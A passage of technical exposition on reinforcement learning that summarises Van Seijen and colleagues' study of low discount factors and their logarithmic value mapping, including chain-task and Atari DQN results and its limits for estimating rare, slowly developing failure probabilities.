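One experiment isolated the effect of γ on learning by using a chain of 50 states with a reward beyond the left end and a penalty beyond the right. Moving left was optimal at every γ. The algorithm updated every state and action in turn, so exploration played no part. With a separate table entry for each state, it learned the optimal policy at every γ. When neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain γ. This cut-off rose as more states shared a parameter, even though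 the parameters could represent the correct values exactly.

A common explanation is that discounting shrinks the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, so learning errors could hide it. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, and performance hardly changed. They then raised all values by 100, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again saw little change.

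Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that low discount factors cause problems because the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, varies too much between states. In a chain without randomness and with a reward only at the left end, a state k steps from the reward has a gap of about γ^(k−1) × (1−γ²). The gaps of two states 48 steps apart then differ by a factor of about 1.6 at γ = 0.99, 160 at γ = 0.9 and almost 3 × 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.5. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that training with squared errors produces errors of similar size in every state, which are far too large for the states with the smallest gaps, but they say this explanation needs further tests.

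### Learning values on a logarithmic scale

Their remedy is to have the network learn the logarithm of the value. The mapping is

f(x) = c × ln(x + γ^k) + d,

where c and d set the scale and γ^k is roughly the smallest value that the network can still represent accurately. On this scale, the gap in the chain is about 2c × ln(1/γ) at every state whose value is well above γ^k, so distance from the reward no longer matters.

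Randomness complicates learning values on a logarithmic scale because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. If the next value is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, the true average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. The algorithm therefore does part of the averaging on the ordinary scale before it takes the logarithm. It converges to the correct values if the step size for the ordinary averaging shrinks to zero. Negative rewards require a second function because negative numbers have no real logarithm. One function estimates the discounted rewards, the other estimates the discounted penalties, and the agent acts on the difference.

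With this mapping, the algorithm solved the chain task at both low and high discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues then added the mapping to DQN, a standard deep learning method, and compared the new version with the original on 55 Atari games. The best γ they found was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for the new version, giving effective horizons of 100 and 25 steps. They report strong performance at 0.96 but doubt that the shorter horizon alone explains it. Much lower values of γ performed worse.

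The paper contains no safety tasks, but the mapping would suit some of the certificates described earlier. In the 500-step example at γ = 0.99, the safe-arrival value of Yun and colleagues is only 0.0066, so an error of 0.01 can hide it. With k = 1,000, c = 1 and d = 0, the mapped values are about −5 for the safe arrival and −10 for a failure, so an error of 0.01 in them is harmless. The mapping does not undo attenuation, so converting the safe-arrival value back still gives 0.0066.

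The method has two weaknesses when applied to failure values. The experiments kept the step size for ordinary averaging fixed at 0.1, which leaves some underestimation, and underestimating a failure probability is unsound. Choosing k is also harder. In the chain task, k = 200 was too small to even out the gaps in the penalty function, because some states had only a tiny chance of ending at the penalty. Van Seijen and colleagues consider this unimportant because avoiding a penalty is typically a short-horizon problem. That is reasonable for a collision, but not for a failure that develops slowly, such as a leak. At γ = 0.99, a failure that happens with probability 0.001 after 500 steps has a discounted value of 0.0000066, and representing it accurately requires a k of at least about 1,200.
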